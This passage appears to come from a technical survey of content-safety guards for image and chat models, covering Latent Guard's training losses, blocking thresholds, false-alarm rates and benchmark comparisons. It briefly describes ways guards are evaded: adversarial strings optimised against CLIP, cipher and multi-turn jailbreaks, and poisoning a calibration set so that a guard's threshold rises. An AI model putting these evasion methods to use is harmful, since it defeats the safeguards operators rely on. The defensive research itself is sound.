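With m = 0.2, the murder pair in the worked example has a loss of 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. For either of the easy negatives, the sum is −0.3, so the loss is 0 and the triplet has no effect on training. With m = 0.1, the murder pair would also have no loss, although its two captions are still close together. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), which trains embeddings of radiology reports, notes that a small margin leaves many triplets inactive, while a large one requires an unrealistic gap between very similar texts.

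Most triplets in an ordinary dataset are easy, so developers have to search for hard ones. To find enough hard negatives, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained the face recognition network in *FaceNet* on batches of about 1,800 pictures. *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) points out that such large batches strain a graphics card's memory. Always picking the hardest negative could make the network give every face the same embedding, so Schroff and colleagues preferred "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin.

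CoPro removes much of this work because each concept comes with a positive and a hard negative, so a triplet loss would be a reasonable alternative for Latent Guard. Khosla and colleagues show that the two losses are closely related with one positive and one negative. In the worked example, the murder pair alone would give a contrastive loss of 0.313, and the two easy negatives add only 0.01. For UniGuard, a triplet loss was competitive with the contrastive loss.

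CoSENT ranks pairs instead of comparing prompts with one anchor:

L = log [ 1 + Σ exp(λ × (s(negative pair) − s(positive pair))) ]

The sum covers every combination of a negative pair and a positive pair in the batch, and λ plays the role of 1/τ. The loss grows when a negative pair has a higher similarity score than a positive pair. The two pairs need not share any text, which could help a guard that applies one threshold to all concepts, as Latent Guard does.

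Suppose that "murder" has a similarity of 0.6 with its unsafe caption and 0.5 with its safe one, while "scars" has 0.4 and 0.3. Latent Guard's loss treats the two concepts as equally well learned, because the gap is 0.1 in both cases and the loss never compares one concept's scores with another's. But no single threshold separates the unsafe captions from the safe ones, since any threshold low enough to catch the unsafe "scars" caption at 0.4 also blocks the safe "murder" caption, "a man gets kissed", at 0.5. With λ = 20, the value in *QureRadEmbed*, the CoSENT loss for these four pairs is 2.16, and nearly all of it comes from the safe "murder" caption scoring higher than the unsafe "scars" caption. Nobody seems to have tried CoSENT on CoPro, but this example is a good reason to try it.

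Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, use CoSENT with only safe and harmful labels. Two harmful prompts count as a positive pair, as do two harmless ones, and a mixed pair is negative. This requires much less of the data than CoPro's concepts and rewrites do. It also trains the encoder to place a request for a bomb recipe near a racist joke, though they have little in common apart from their label. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) warns that CoSENT works well with trustworthy labels but picks up the noise in coarse ones. That warning would apply to CoPro's labels, which are rather loose.

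A prototype loss first averages the embeddings of each group to get its prototype. It then trains each example to be nearer to its own group's prototype than to any other:

L = −log [ exp(−d(z, own prototype)) / Σₖ exp(−d(z, prototype k)) ]

Here z is the example's embedding, d is a distance, and k runs over all the groups. If the groups were CoPro's concepts, each batch would need several captions per concept, which is the opposite of Latent Guard's rule. If the groups were "safe" and "unsafe", the embeddings for every kind of harm would have to cluster around one point. This version did much worse than the contrastive loss in UniGuard.

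Latent Guard's concept embedding is partly like a prototype, since matching prompts should lie near it. Unlike a prototype, which needs example captions, it comes from the concept's name.

### Settings and cost

Training Latent Guard took only about 30 minutes on one Nvidia 3090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Training runs for 1,000 steps of 64 concepts each, which covers 64,000 caption pairs, or about two passes through CoPro's training set. Because the text encoder stays unchanged, an operator who trains repeatedly can store its output and reuse it in later runs.

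The table compares the settings with those of two guards for language models. JDPI is Qiu and Li's system.

| | Latent Guard | UniGuard | JDPI, first phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained part | Layer of 1.3 million parameters | Whole model of 0.6 billion parameters | Sentence encoder |
| Loss | Contrastive | Contrastive, plus classification and calibration losses | CoSENT |
| Batch | 64 concepts, each with a caption pair | 16 cases, with two versions of each | 8 pairs |
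| Length of training | 1,000 steps | 2 passes | 5 passes over about 16,000 pairs |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. Latent Guard can use a large one because its layer is new, while the other two adjust pretrained models that large steps could damage. Liu and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, a standard method for computing the changes, with a weight decay of 0.01, which keeps the weights from growing too large.

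Larger batches supply more negatives. Khosla and colleagues trained with up to 6,144 images per batch but found 2,048 enough for most purposes. Latent Guard can probably use smaller batches because every concept comes with its own hard negative, whereas a random batch of photographs may contain none. Liu and colleagues don't report results for other batch sizes.

### Signs that training is going wrong

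The rule against repeated concepts compares spelling, so it allows concepts that overlap in meaning. CoPro's seed terms for violence include both "murder" and "murderer". If both are in a batch, a caption about a murderer counts as a negative for "murder", although it plainly describes one. Such a caption is a false negative, which here means a wrongly chosen training example, not a harmful prompt that the guard misses.

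Even a few false negatives can do a lot of damage, because the loss pushes hardest on whatever is closest to the anchor. If the worked example also had a murderer caption with a similarity of 0.55, that caption would have a 31% share, compared with 19% for "a man gets kissed". The strongest push would then teach the layer to treat murderers as unrelated to murder. If concepts are sampled evenly, a concept with ten near-synonyms among the 578 would appear with about one of them in an average batch.

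An operator who lists both "murder" and "murderer" may never notice the problem, because the other concept still catches the prompt. It shows when the list has only one of them. The operator can test for it by removing "murderer" from the blocklist and checking whether "murder" still catches the captions for "murderer". If it doesn't, the operator can compare the concepts' embeddings before training and keep very similar ones out of the same batch, or leave their captions out of each other's denominators. The similarity cutoff shouldn't exclude too many pairs, because the layer also has to learn distinctions between related harms.

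A "safe" rewrite that still contains the harm causes the same problem every time its pair comes up. Schroff and colleagues warned that mislabelled faces would dominate a search for the hardest examples in a whole dataset. Mislabelled pairs similarly tend to dominate a contrastive loss at a low temperature. A person should therefore start by reading the pairs whose "safe" caption stays close to the concept late in training.

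With 128 prompts in a batch, a layer that gives every prompt the same embedding has a loss of log 128, or 4.85, per concept. If the loss stays near this value, the layer isn't learning or has collapsed to a single point. A loss that drops almost to zero within a few steps suggests that the negatives are too easy, as in the worked example without the safe pair. It helps to record the average similarity separately for positives, paired safe prompts and other negatives, because the total loss can fall while the first two averages stay close together.

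The loss can also be low when the guard has learned only the concept words. In that case, AUC is high on plain validation captions but close to that of untrained CLIP on synonyms, as in the run without safe prompts. Tight clusters don't guarantee good detection either. When Qiu and Li trained their encoder further to sharpen the groups within harmful prompts, the groups became much tighter, but detection got slightly worse. The best time to stop training is when AUC on rephrased validation prompts stops rising, regardless of the loss or how the plots look.

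## Turning distances into a decision to block

After training, the guard measures how far a prompt lies from each concept on the blocklist. The operator has to decide how small a distance must be for the guard to refuse the request. Latent Guard uses the same threshold for every concept, which makes its decisions easy to explain but also sensitive to the length of the list and the kind of prompts users send.

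### The blocking rule

For each concept c, the guard computes the cosine distance D between the concept's embedding, h_c, and the prompt's embedding for that concept, h_p,c. Liu and colleagues call the threshold γ (gamma) and use this rule:

allow the prompt if D(h_c, h_p,c) ≥ γ for every c on the list; otherwise block it

Only the smallest distance matters. The table applies the rule to three concepts, with invented distances and a threshold of 0.5.

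| Prompt | "murder" | "fascism" | "alcoholic" | Smallest distance | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "a man gets murdered" | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.08 | block |
| "a man gets kissed" | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 | allow |
| "a drunk crowd salutes a dictator" | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 | block |
| "guests raise a toast at a wedding" | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.46 | block |

The wedding prompt is a false alarm. It is far from "murder" and "fascism", but its distance of 0.46 from "alcoholic" is enough to block it. If the operator removes "alcoholic" from the list, the guard allows the wedding prompt and still blocks the dictator prompt. The operator can also record the nearest concept as the reason for each refusal, which makes a bad entry easy to find.

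### Coverage and false alarms on a longer list

Adding a concept to the list can lower a prompt's smallest distance but never raise it. With a fixed threshold, the longer list therefore catches at least as many harmful prompts and wrongly flags at least as many harmless ones.

If each concept wrongly matches a harmless prompt with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of a false alarm with N concepts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.05%, this is 7% for 145 concepts and 25% for 578. Related concepts tend to match the same prompts, so the real increase should be smaller for a list with many near-synonyms.

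Latent Guard++, a student project at Carnegie Mellon University by Chien, Wong and Anantarangsi, reports results much like this. The students reproduced Latent Guard and used one threshold for all tests. On plain captions, with the 578 training concepts as the blocklist, the guard wrongly flagged 25.7% of the safe captions and missed 0.7% of the unsafe ones. With the 145 held-out concepts and their own captions, it wrongly flagged 9.3% of the safe captions and missed 17.2% of the unsafe ones. The captions differ between the two tests, so the length of the blocklist isn't the only possible cause.

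Accuracy was 86.8% both times, but the errors were of opposite kinds. This difference also explains why Latent Guard's accuracy on the training concepts is only 86.8% despite an AUC of 0.985. It ranks these captions very well, but the shared threshold is too strict for a list of 578 concepts.

Liu and colleagues tested shorter blocklists by deleting concepts at random, without retraining the guard. The table shows accuracy in percent. I2P++ is their mixture of I2P prompts and COCO captions.

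| Test captions | Full list | 50% of list | 25% of list | 10% of list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training concepts, plain | 86.8 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 81.0 |
| Training concepts, synonym | 82.8 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 77.2 |
| Training concepts, adversarial | 82.9 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 74.0 |
| Held-out concepts, plain | 86.7 | 80.9 | 74.0 | 62.0 |
| Held-out concepts, synonym | 82.4 | 77.7 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| Held-out concepts, adversarial | 81.9 | 72.9 | 70.3 | 57.1 |
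| Unsafe Diffusion | 79.4 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| I2P++ | 70.1 | 62.9 | 59.6 | 56.1 |

Deleting half the training concepts has little effect on CoPro. The remaining concepts probably catch many of the same captions, and each deletion also removes some false alarms. Performance drops more with the held-out list, since a tenth of it is only 14 or 15 concepts.

With half the list, Latent Guard's score on Unsafe Diffusion drops to 60%, which is worse than blocking every prompt. The students' results imply that about 65% of the prompts are unsafe, so a guard that blocked everything would score about 65%. An operator probably gains more from adding a concept in an area the list doesn't cover than from adding another synonym for "murder".

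False alarms will usually limit the length of the list long before time or memory does. For one prompt and 578 concepts, the check takes about one millisecond and 13 MB of graphics memory. Liu and colleagues also tried 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 concepts, in batches of various sizes, and the slowest run took about 35 milliseconds. According to the layer's formulas, the attention queries depend only on the concept, as the concept embeddings do, so the operator can compute both in advance.

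### What goes wrong with a fixed threshold

Liu and colleagues chose one threshold for all six CoPro test sets, using CoPro's validation data. For Unsafe Diffusion and I2P++, they tuned it again on each dataset. Chien and colleagues kept the CoPro threshold throughout, which is closer to what happens when an operator installs the guard without labelled prompts from its own users. (Their threshold is 4.47 on a scale where higher scores mean more risk, so it isn't a cosine distance.)

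| | Safe prompts wrongly flagged | Unsafe prompts missed | Accuracy, CoPro threshold | Accuracy, retuned by Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 74.6% | 2.6% | 72.3% | 79.4% |
| I2P++ | 75.5% | 9.8% | 57.4% | 70.1% |

The guard blocked three quarters of the safe half of I2P++, which consists of captions for everyday photographs. The reproduction seems faithful, because its accuracy on all six CoPro test sets is within about 0.1 points of the original. The most likely explanation is that the CoPro threshold fits CoPro's very positive safe captions but not ordinary ones.

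The students also read the guard's errors and found that it tended to miss captions for words with several meanings, such as "muscular" and "liberal", and to raise false alarms around concepts with only a bad meaning, such as "pornographic content". A sentence about playful innuendos at a dull business meeting scored 13.46. Raising the threshold enough to let it through would also let through many harmful prompts.

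Other errors came from CoPro's labels. The dataset marks every prompt containing "hip-hopper" as unsafe, which the students call discriminatory. A prompt about a charismatic hip-hopper on stage scored −1.57, well below the threshold, so the guard sensibly allowed it, but this was counted as a miss because of the label.

As a remedy, the students had a language model set the threshold for each prompt:

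γ = α × γ_low + (1 − α) × γ_high

The formula works if α is the estimated risk, from 0 to 1. The project's text describes α the other way round, which would loosen the check for risky prompts. With limits of −19.5 and 6.5, a risk of 0.8 gives a strict threshold of −14.3, and a risk of 0.1 gives a looser one of 3.9. Accuracy rose to 82.2% on Unsafe Diffusion and 71.3% on I2P++.

That is a large gain over the fixed threshold, but only 2.8 and 1.2 points more than Liu and colleagues got by retuning a single threshold on each dataset. The method also requires a language model call for every prompt, so it loses the guard's speed. The language model alone scored 82.4% on Unsafe Diffusion, so the guard added nothing there. The guard helped on I2P++, where the language model alone scored 65.9%.

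Another version makes fewer calls to the language model by using it only for prompts that score close to the threshold. Rechecking prompts within three points of the threshold raised accuracy to 81.9% on Unsafe Diffusion and 65.8% on I2P++, but lowered it from 86.8% to 79.1% on plain captions about held-out concepts. The language model classified about two thirds of the captions labeled unsafe in CoPro as safe, so loose labels may account for part of that drop.

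### Matching concepts compared with classifying prompts

A direct classifier gives each prompt one score without using a concept list. Liu and colleagues trained one with the same architecture, text encoder and captions as Latent Guard. It was less accurate than concept matching, scoring 0.737 compared with 0.794 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.654 compared with 0.701 on I2P++. They attribute the difference to the emphasis on concepts in Latent Guard's training.

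The threshold could also explain why the classifier trails Latent Guard by 5.7 points on Unsafe Diffusion and 4.7 on I2P++. Liu and colleagues retuned Latent Guard's threshold on both datasets and don't mention doing so for the classifier. Retuning gained Latent Guard 7 points on Unsafe Diffusion and 13 on I2P++ over the students' fixed threshold. If the classifier kept a threshold from CoPro, retuning it might close or reverse the gap. Comparing the two systems' AUC would show whether the threshold is responsible.

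The case for concept matching is stronger on flexibility than on accuracy, since the operator can edit the list without retraining.

### JDPI and distances to harmful and benign prototypes

Latent Guard has reference points for harm but none for harmless prompts. Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference (JDPI), a guard for chat models that Qiu and Li published in November 2026, has reference points for both. It needs only safe and harmful labels, not concepts. Qiu and Li wanted to know whether contrastive training arranges the embeddings well enough that a separate classifier isn't needed.

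JDPI works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose sentence encoder, with the CoSENT loss.
2. Sort the harmful examples into 4 to 12 clusters and take the centre of each as a prototype. Do the same for the benign examples.
3. For a new input, measure the cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype (d_h) and to the nearest benign one (d_b).
4. Convert the two distances into a score, and flag the input if the score reaches the threshold:

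score = exp(−d_h / T) / [ exp(−d_h / T) + exp(−d_b / T) ]

T is a temperature that controls how extreme the scores are. With d_h = 0.2, d_b = 0.6 and T = 0.5, the score is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.30), or 0.69. Lowering T to 0.1 raises the score to 0.98. Qiu and Li chose the temperature and threshold that gave the highest accuracy on validation data.

The score depends only on the difference between the two distances. A prompt at distances 1.2 and 1.6 also scores 0.69, although it is far from everything in the guard's training data. Latent Guard would allow such a prompt because it is not close to any concept. JDPI may flag or pass it, depending on which distant prototype is nearer.

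Qiu and Li tested JDPI on four benchmarks:

- WildGuardMix has ordinary and adversarial prompts.
- The WildJailbreak test has adversarial prompts, including harmless ones that resemble attacks.
- BeaverTails has questions paired with answers.
- TomGibbs has attacks that disguise words with a cipher and spread the request over several turns.

They compared JDPI with a logistic regression classifier on the same embeddings, and with Llama Guard 3-8B, an open guard model from Meta. The TomGibbs row covers complete prompts, not separate turns.

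| Benchmark | JDPI, harmful missed | JDPI, false alarms | JDPI AUC | Classifier AUC | Llama Guard 3 AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuardMix | 6.63% | 5.02% | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.678 |
| WildJailbreak | 4.68% | 4.85% | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.728 |
| BeaverTails | 23.08% | 15.10% | 0.877 | 0.894 | 0.704 |
| TomGibbs | 9.86% | 10.98% | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.654 |

Contrastive tuning raised JDPI's accuracy by 9 to 18 points, depending on the benchmark, and the classifier's by 4 to 13. On WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, measuring distances with JDPI after tuning worked about as well as training a classifier. The classifier was more accurate on BeaverTails, by 1.8 points, and on TomGibbs, by 5.6 points, although JDPI had a slightly higher AUC on TomGibbs. Qiu and Li used a single random seed, 42, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs, and gaps of 0.001 could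 easily be noise.

JDPI also used 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples than the classifier, but this saving depends on the design of the experiment. Qiu and Li trained the classifier on a separate set of up to 36,000 examples. They could also have trained it on the examples they had already used to tune the encoder and build the prototypes, which would have required no extra labels. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that prototypes reduce the amount of labelling needed.

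JDPI's lead over Llama Guard 3 mostly reflects a difference in training data, because Qiu and Li adapted JDPI to each benchmark but used Llama Guard 3 as released.

### Moving JDPI to another dataset

Qiu and Li also trained on each benchmark and tested on the other three, which gives 12 transfers. In the two between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, some prompt texts appear in both the source's development data and the target's test set. The other ten give a fairer comparison with Llama Guard 3 than the table does, and the results are much closer. JDPI's AUC was higher in six and lower in four.

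JDPI averaged 71.9% accuracy over all 12 transfers and the classifier 70.3%, which Qiu and Li describe as stronger robustness across datasets. Most of the lead comes from the three transfers from TomGibbs, the smallest training set, where JDPI led by an average of 5.7 points. Over the other nine, it led by an average of 0.2 points.

JDPI wrongly flagged 32.6% of benign inputs on average, compared with 47.3% for the classifier, but it missed 26.0% of harmful inputs, compared with 16.7% for the classifier. Their average AUCs differed by only 0.0055, so the two methods ranked inputs about equally well and JDPI's thresholds happened to transfer better. Neither guard would be usable at these error rates. When trained on BeaverTails, for example, JDPI missed 58% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak.

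### Replaying conversations turn by turn

A guard for a chat model has to decide before the conversation is over. Qiu and Li replayed 896 TomGibbs conversations and counted each as blocked if the guard flagged it at any turn. Each turn adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each extra entry in a blocklist does. With a 5% false alarm rate per turn and ten independent turns, the guard would block about 40% of harmless conversations.

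JDPI missed 6.3% of the harmful conversations and blocked 51.2% of the harmless ones when it was given only the current turn. When it was given all the user's turns so far, it missed 4.2% and blocked 22.0%. With all the turns, it blocked 45% of the conversations that had toxic vocabulary but a harmless goal, and none of the entirely benign ones.

The classifier blocked every conversation, harmful or not, but the advantage of prototypes over it depends on the version of the encoder. After the first phase of training, JDPI also blocked every conversation. The reported results come from the fifth round of a second phase, which sharpens the groups within the harmful class. After the fourth round, the classifier was more accurate than JDPI, at 87.6% to 83.5%, when both used the whole history.

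The threshold is probably the main reason for these swings. Qiu and Li chose it using complete prompts and then applied it to unfinished conversations, which may score quite differently. JDPI's threshold moved from 0.25 after the first phase to 0.60 after the fifth round. An operator should choose the threshold using conversations cut off at various turns, and count errors per conversation.

### How many flagged prompts are harmful

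About half of the prompts in the WildGuardMix test are harmful. In real traffic the share is usually much smaller, which changes what a flag means. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and that JDPI keeps its WildGuardMix error rates:

- It catches 93.37% of the 100 harmful prompts, or about 93.
- It wrongly flags 5.02% of the 9,900 harmless prompts, or about 497.
- Of the 590 flagged prompts, 93 are harmful, or about 16%.

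So five of every six refusals would be mistakes, even though the guard is about 94% accurate on its benchmark. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Harmful share of traffic | Share of flagged prompts that are harmful |
| --- | --- |
| 53.1% (the WildGuardMix test) | 95% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Dividing a guard's catch rate by its false alarm rate gives a quick way to judge it. JDPI is 93.37 / 5.02, or 18.6, times as likely to flag a harmful prompt as a harmless one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, shows that when 1% of cases are positive, any yes-or-no test needs a ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be right. JDPI's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5.02% to 0.94% to reach that ratio at the same catch rate.

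Latent Guard has the same problem and a lower catch rate. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) set its threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts on each of five image generators, and it caught 40% to 43% of unsafe prompts on average. If 1% of prompts were unsafe, about 8% of the prompts it flagged would actually be unsafe.

Estimates of the real harmful share depend on the tool used. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, one classifier flagged 6.05% of user turns and another flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. These figures include false alarms, so they don't directly measure harm. For image prompts, *DiffusionDB* (2022) reports that people confirmed only 36% of the prompts that a text detector had flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. An operator should label a random sample of its own traffic, because labelling only flagged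 prompts can't reveal what the guard misses.

### Choosing a threshold for real traffic

A guard's default threshold is a poor starting point. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that two guard models had their best F1 near a threshold of 0.1 rather than the usual 0.5. But the threshold with the best F1 on a benchmark is also a poor target, because it depends on the benchmark's mix of harmful and harmless prompts. If harmful prompts are rarer in deployment than in the benchmark, the best threshold usually requires stronger evidence of harm before blocking.

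Accuracy is no better as a target, because with 1% harmful traffic, a guard that allows everything is 99% accurate, while JDPI would be 95% accurate. The decision should depend on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. In the example, JDPI stops 93 harmful prompts but wrongly refuses 497 harmless ones, so it is worth using only if missing a harmful prompt is more than about five times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Missing a request for instructions to build a weapon may be that bad, while missing a request for a mildly gory picture may not be.

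Once the operator has decided how many false alarms are acceptable, harmless prompts are enough to set the threshold. Li and colleagues do this for their own detector by comparing each new score s with the scores of n safe prompts that they kept out of training:

rank(s) = (1 + number of safe prompts that score at least s) / (n + 1)

The detector blocks a request if its rank is at most α, the target false alarm rate. With 200 safe prompts and a target of 5%, it blocks a request if no more than nine of the safe prompts score at least as high as the request. The smallest possible rank is then 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the detector can't block anything at a target of 0.1% unless it has at least 999 safe prompts.

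This method keeps the average false alarm rate at or below the target only if the safe prompts resemble the harmless prompts in live traffic. With a set of 200 safe prompts, the rate can easily be one or two percentage points above or below 5%. With 10,000, the difference shrinks to a few tenths of a point.

Making the calibration set resemble real requests is the harder condition to meet. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tests an unrelated method for chat models that is also called Latent Guard. At one threshold, that method flagged 30% of benign reworded prompts, so the paper's main comparisons use a threshold set on benign reworded prompts instead. An operator's calibration set should likewise include the odd, long and badly spelled requests that real users send.

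The right false alarm rate also depends on what happens after a flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's safeguards against giving help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For classifiers that refuse requests directly, the researchers chose thresholds that flag 0.1% of WildChat. When a lightweight classifier only passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, they let it flag about 10% of traffic, because a false alarm then uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

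A threshold can also go out of date when the underlying model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used small classifiers on the internal states of language models, with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then updated each model but left the classifiers and thresholds unchanged. In 10 of 18 tests the false alarm rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Monitoring AUC alone would have missed this, because AUC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these tests. An update can shift all the scores together without changing their order, which leaves AUC the same.

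Scoring a stored set of benign prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold brought the false alarm rate back to its target without new labels. The same routine suits Latent Guard whenever the operator adds concepts, since a longer concept list also raises this rate.

The stored prompts need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim replaced 10 of the 1,000 prompts in a reference set with high-scoring harmful ones. A target of 1% puts the threshold near the tenth-highest score, so ten planted prompts are enough to raise it to their own scores. Once the threshold was reset, the guard flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

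## How well the guards perform on text-to-image benchmarks

Latent Guard did well in its developers' 2024 tests but much worse when other groups ran it on their own prompts, and several newer detectors beat it by a wide margin. The newer detectors' scores may also be inflated. Their harmful and harmless test prompts usually come from different sources, so a detector can score well by learning to recognise the source.

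### Latent Guard and four other filters on CoPro

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with four other filters:

- A blocklist flags any prompt that contains a listed concept word.
- CLIPScore applies a threshold to CLIP's own distances, without further training.
- BERTScore does the same with distances from BERT, comparing the two texts token by token.
- WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, judges the whole prompt without using the concept list.

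The table gives accuracy in percent on CoPro's six test sets, with AUC in brackets for the three filters that use a threshold. Half of the prompts in each set are safe, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test captions | Blocklist | CLIPScore | BERTScore | Language model | Latent Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training concepts, plain | 80.5 | 62.8 (0.697) | 63.2 (0.783) | 74.7 | 86.8 (0.985) |
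| Training concepts, synonym | 54.9 | 55.7 (0.587) | 54.9 (0.591) | 76.4 | 82.8 (0.914) |
| Training concepts, adversarial | 58.7 | 50.4 (0.504) | 50.9 (0.481) | 86.7 | 82.9 (0.908) |
| Held-out concepts, plain | 89.5 | 67.2 (0.733) | 73.9 (0.832) | 74.6 | 86.7 (0.944) |
| Held-out concepts, synonym | 48.2 | 57.2 (0.596) | 59.4 (0.622) | 75.7 | 82.4 (0.913) |
| Held-out concepts, adversarial | 49.4 | 53.3 (0.560) | 51.2 (0.556) | 86.2 | 81.9 (0.915) |

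Latent Guard came first on three sets and second on the other three. The blocklist beat it by 2.8 points on plain captions about held-out concepts. Those captions are supposed to contain the listed word, which is the ideal case for a word list. On synonyms and adversarial strings, the blocklist did little better than guessing, and sometimes slightly worse.

The language model beat Latent Guard by about four points on both adversarial sets. Oddly, it did better on these captions than on plain ones. The plain and adversarial sets share the same safe captions, so the rise from 74.7% to 86.7% means the model caught 24 percentage points more of the unsafe captions once gibberish had replaced the harmful word. It probably flagged them because of the gibberish itself. CoPro can't be used to test this, because none of its safe captions contain gibberish. A filter that flagged every garbled prompt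 would score well on these sets but would also refuse harmless prompts with bad spelling.

The language model's advantage doesn't extend to all attacks. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with adversarial strings from three other attack programs, Latent Guard's accuracy was 80.1% to 87.0% and the language model's was 71.8% to 79.3%. All three programs optimise their strings against CLIP's embeddings, which Latent Guard reads directly.

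### Results on Unsafe Diffusion and I2P++

Unsafe Diffusion contains both safe and unsafe prompts. I2P contains only unsafe ones, so Liu and colleagues added COCO captions to make I2P++. In both tests, the blocklist, CLIPScore, BERTScore and Latent Guard used the 578 training concepts.

The team also generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, replaced the picture for each blocked prompt with a blank one, and ran NudeNet and Q16 on the results. The last column gives the share of all Unsafe Diffusion pictures that the two detectors still flagged as inappropriate.

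| Filter | Unsafe Diffusion, accuracy | Unsafe Diffusion, AUC | I2P++, accuracy | I2P++, AUC | Unsafe Diffusion, inappropriate pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | – | 47.1% |
| Blocklist | 47.2% | – | 48.5% | – | 31.5% |
| CLIPScore | 72.6% | 0.641 | 52.6% | 0.299 | 19.3% |
| BERTScore | 69.9% | 0.749 | 67.1% | 0.697 | 17.8% |
| Language model | 75.2% | – | 65.0% | – | 13.8% |
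| Latent Guard | 79.4% | 0.873 | 70.1% | 0.749 | 2.9% |

Latent Guard did best in every column. On I2P, it reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 36.5% to 6.6%. A version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had retrained not to generate sexual and other unsafe content still had rates of 31.2% on I2P and 32.1% on Unsafe Diffusion.

The picture results are impressive, but they don't measure false alarms. A filter that blocked every prompt would produce only blank pictures and score a perfect 0%. On Unsafe Diffusion, Latent Guard prevented about 94% of the inappropriate pictures. If it also caught 94% of the unsafe prompts, which make up about 65% of the dataset, its accuracy of 79.4% implies that it wrongly blocked nearly half of the safe ones. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure could differ, for instance if the picture test used another threshold.

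The detectors may also have missed some harmful pictures. According to *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, existing detectors, including Q16, don't reliably recognise all 14 of its categories of risky image.

### How well these results support generalisation

Liu and colleagues say Latent Guard generalises well to the two outside datasets. However, retuning the threshold on each dataset gave it an advantage over the language model, which has no threshold to tune. At the CoPro threshold, Chien and colleagues' reproduction of Latent Guard was less accurate than the language model on both datasets. So Latent Guard outperforms even this old model only if the operator has labelled prompts from the new source to tune the threshold on.

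The language model was a weak baseline. The more recent one that Chien and colleagues used outperformed even the retuned Latent Guard on Unsafe Diffusion, though not on I2P++. A current model would probably do better.

Another problem with I2P++ is that its safe and unsafe prompts come from different sources. People wrote the unsafe prompts for image generators, while the safe prompts are short descriptions of photographs. This difference can affect results a lot, as CLIPScore's AUC of 0.299 shows. CLIPScore ranked a random safe prompt as riskier than a random unsafe one about 70% of the time. Reversing the score, so that prompts far from every harmful concept count as risky, would give an AUC of 0.701, slightly better than BERTScore's and not far below Latent Guard's 0.749.

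The reversed rule makes no sense as a test for harm. It probably works because I2P's prompts tend to be longer than COCO's captions, and extra words move a prompt away from any single concept. This difference in length may have made the benchmark harder for Latent Guard, which flags prompts that are close to a concept, but it makes it much easier for any detector trained on prompts from the same two sources.

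Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on generated data may cause a distribution shift, and that operators may need to add training data resembling their own traffic. The AUC of 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion is still good evidence that the guard learned something useful beyond CoPro, since tuning the threshold can't raise the AUC.

### Tests of Latent Guard by other groups

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, tested Latent Guard on more than 30,000 prompts. The safe prompts were COCO captions, filtered to remove any with sensitive words. The unsafe ones came from I2P, the message board 4chan, other collections of explicit prompts, and five attack programs. Latent Guard caught 50.2% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 14.0% of the safe ones. Its AUC was 0.758, close to a free text classifier's 0.763 and well below the 0.862 of OpenAI's Moderation API. At a 1% false positive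 rate, Latent Guard caught 16.9% of the unsafe prompts and the Moderation API caught 49.7%.

Latent Guard caught 97.2% of the 4chan prompts, which are mostly derogatory statements, but only 24.5% of the milder I2P prompts and 35.8% of the harsher ones. The 4chan prompts suit Latent Guard unusually well because slurs are common among CoPro's hate concepts. They are also easy to catch, since three of the other filters caught all of them. The 4chan prompts come from the Unsafe Diffusion project, and if Liu and colleagues' version of that dataset contained many of them, that would help explain why Latent Guard did so much better on it than on I2P++.

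*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller test, with 647 prompts from I2P and 647 captions from COCO. Latent Guard's AUC was 0.669. To catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, it would have had to flag 85.6% of the safe captions. On a second set, which included adversarial versions of sexual prompts, its AUC was 0.705 and its false positive rate at the same 95% detection rate was 79.2%. Across the two tests, Latent Guard's average AUC was 0.687 and that of OpenAI's filter was 0.910.

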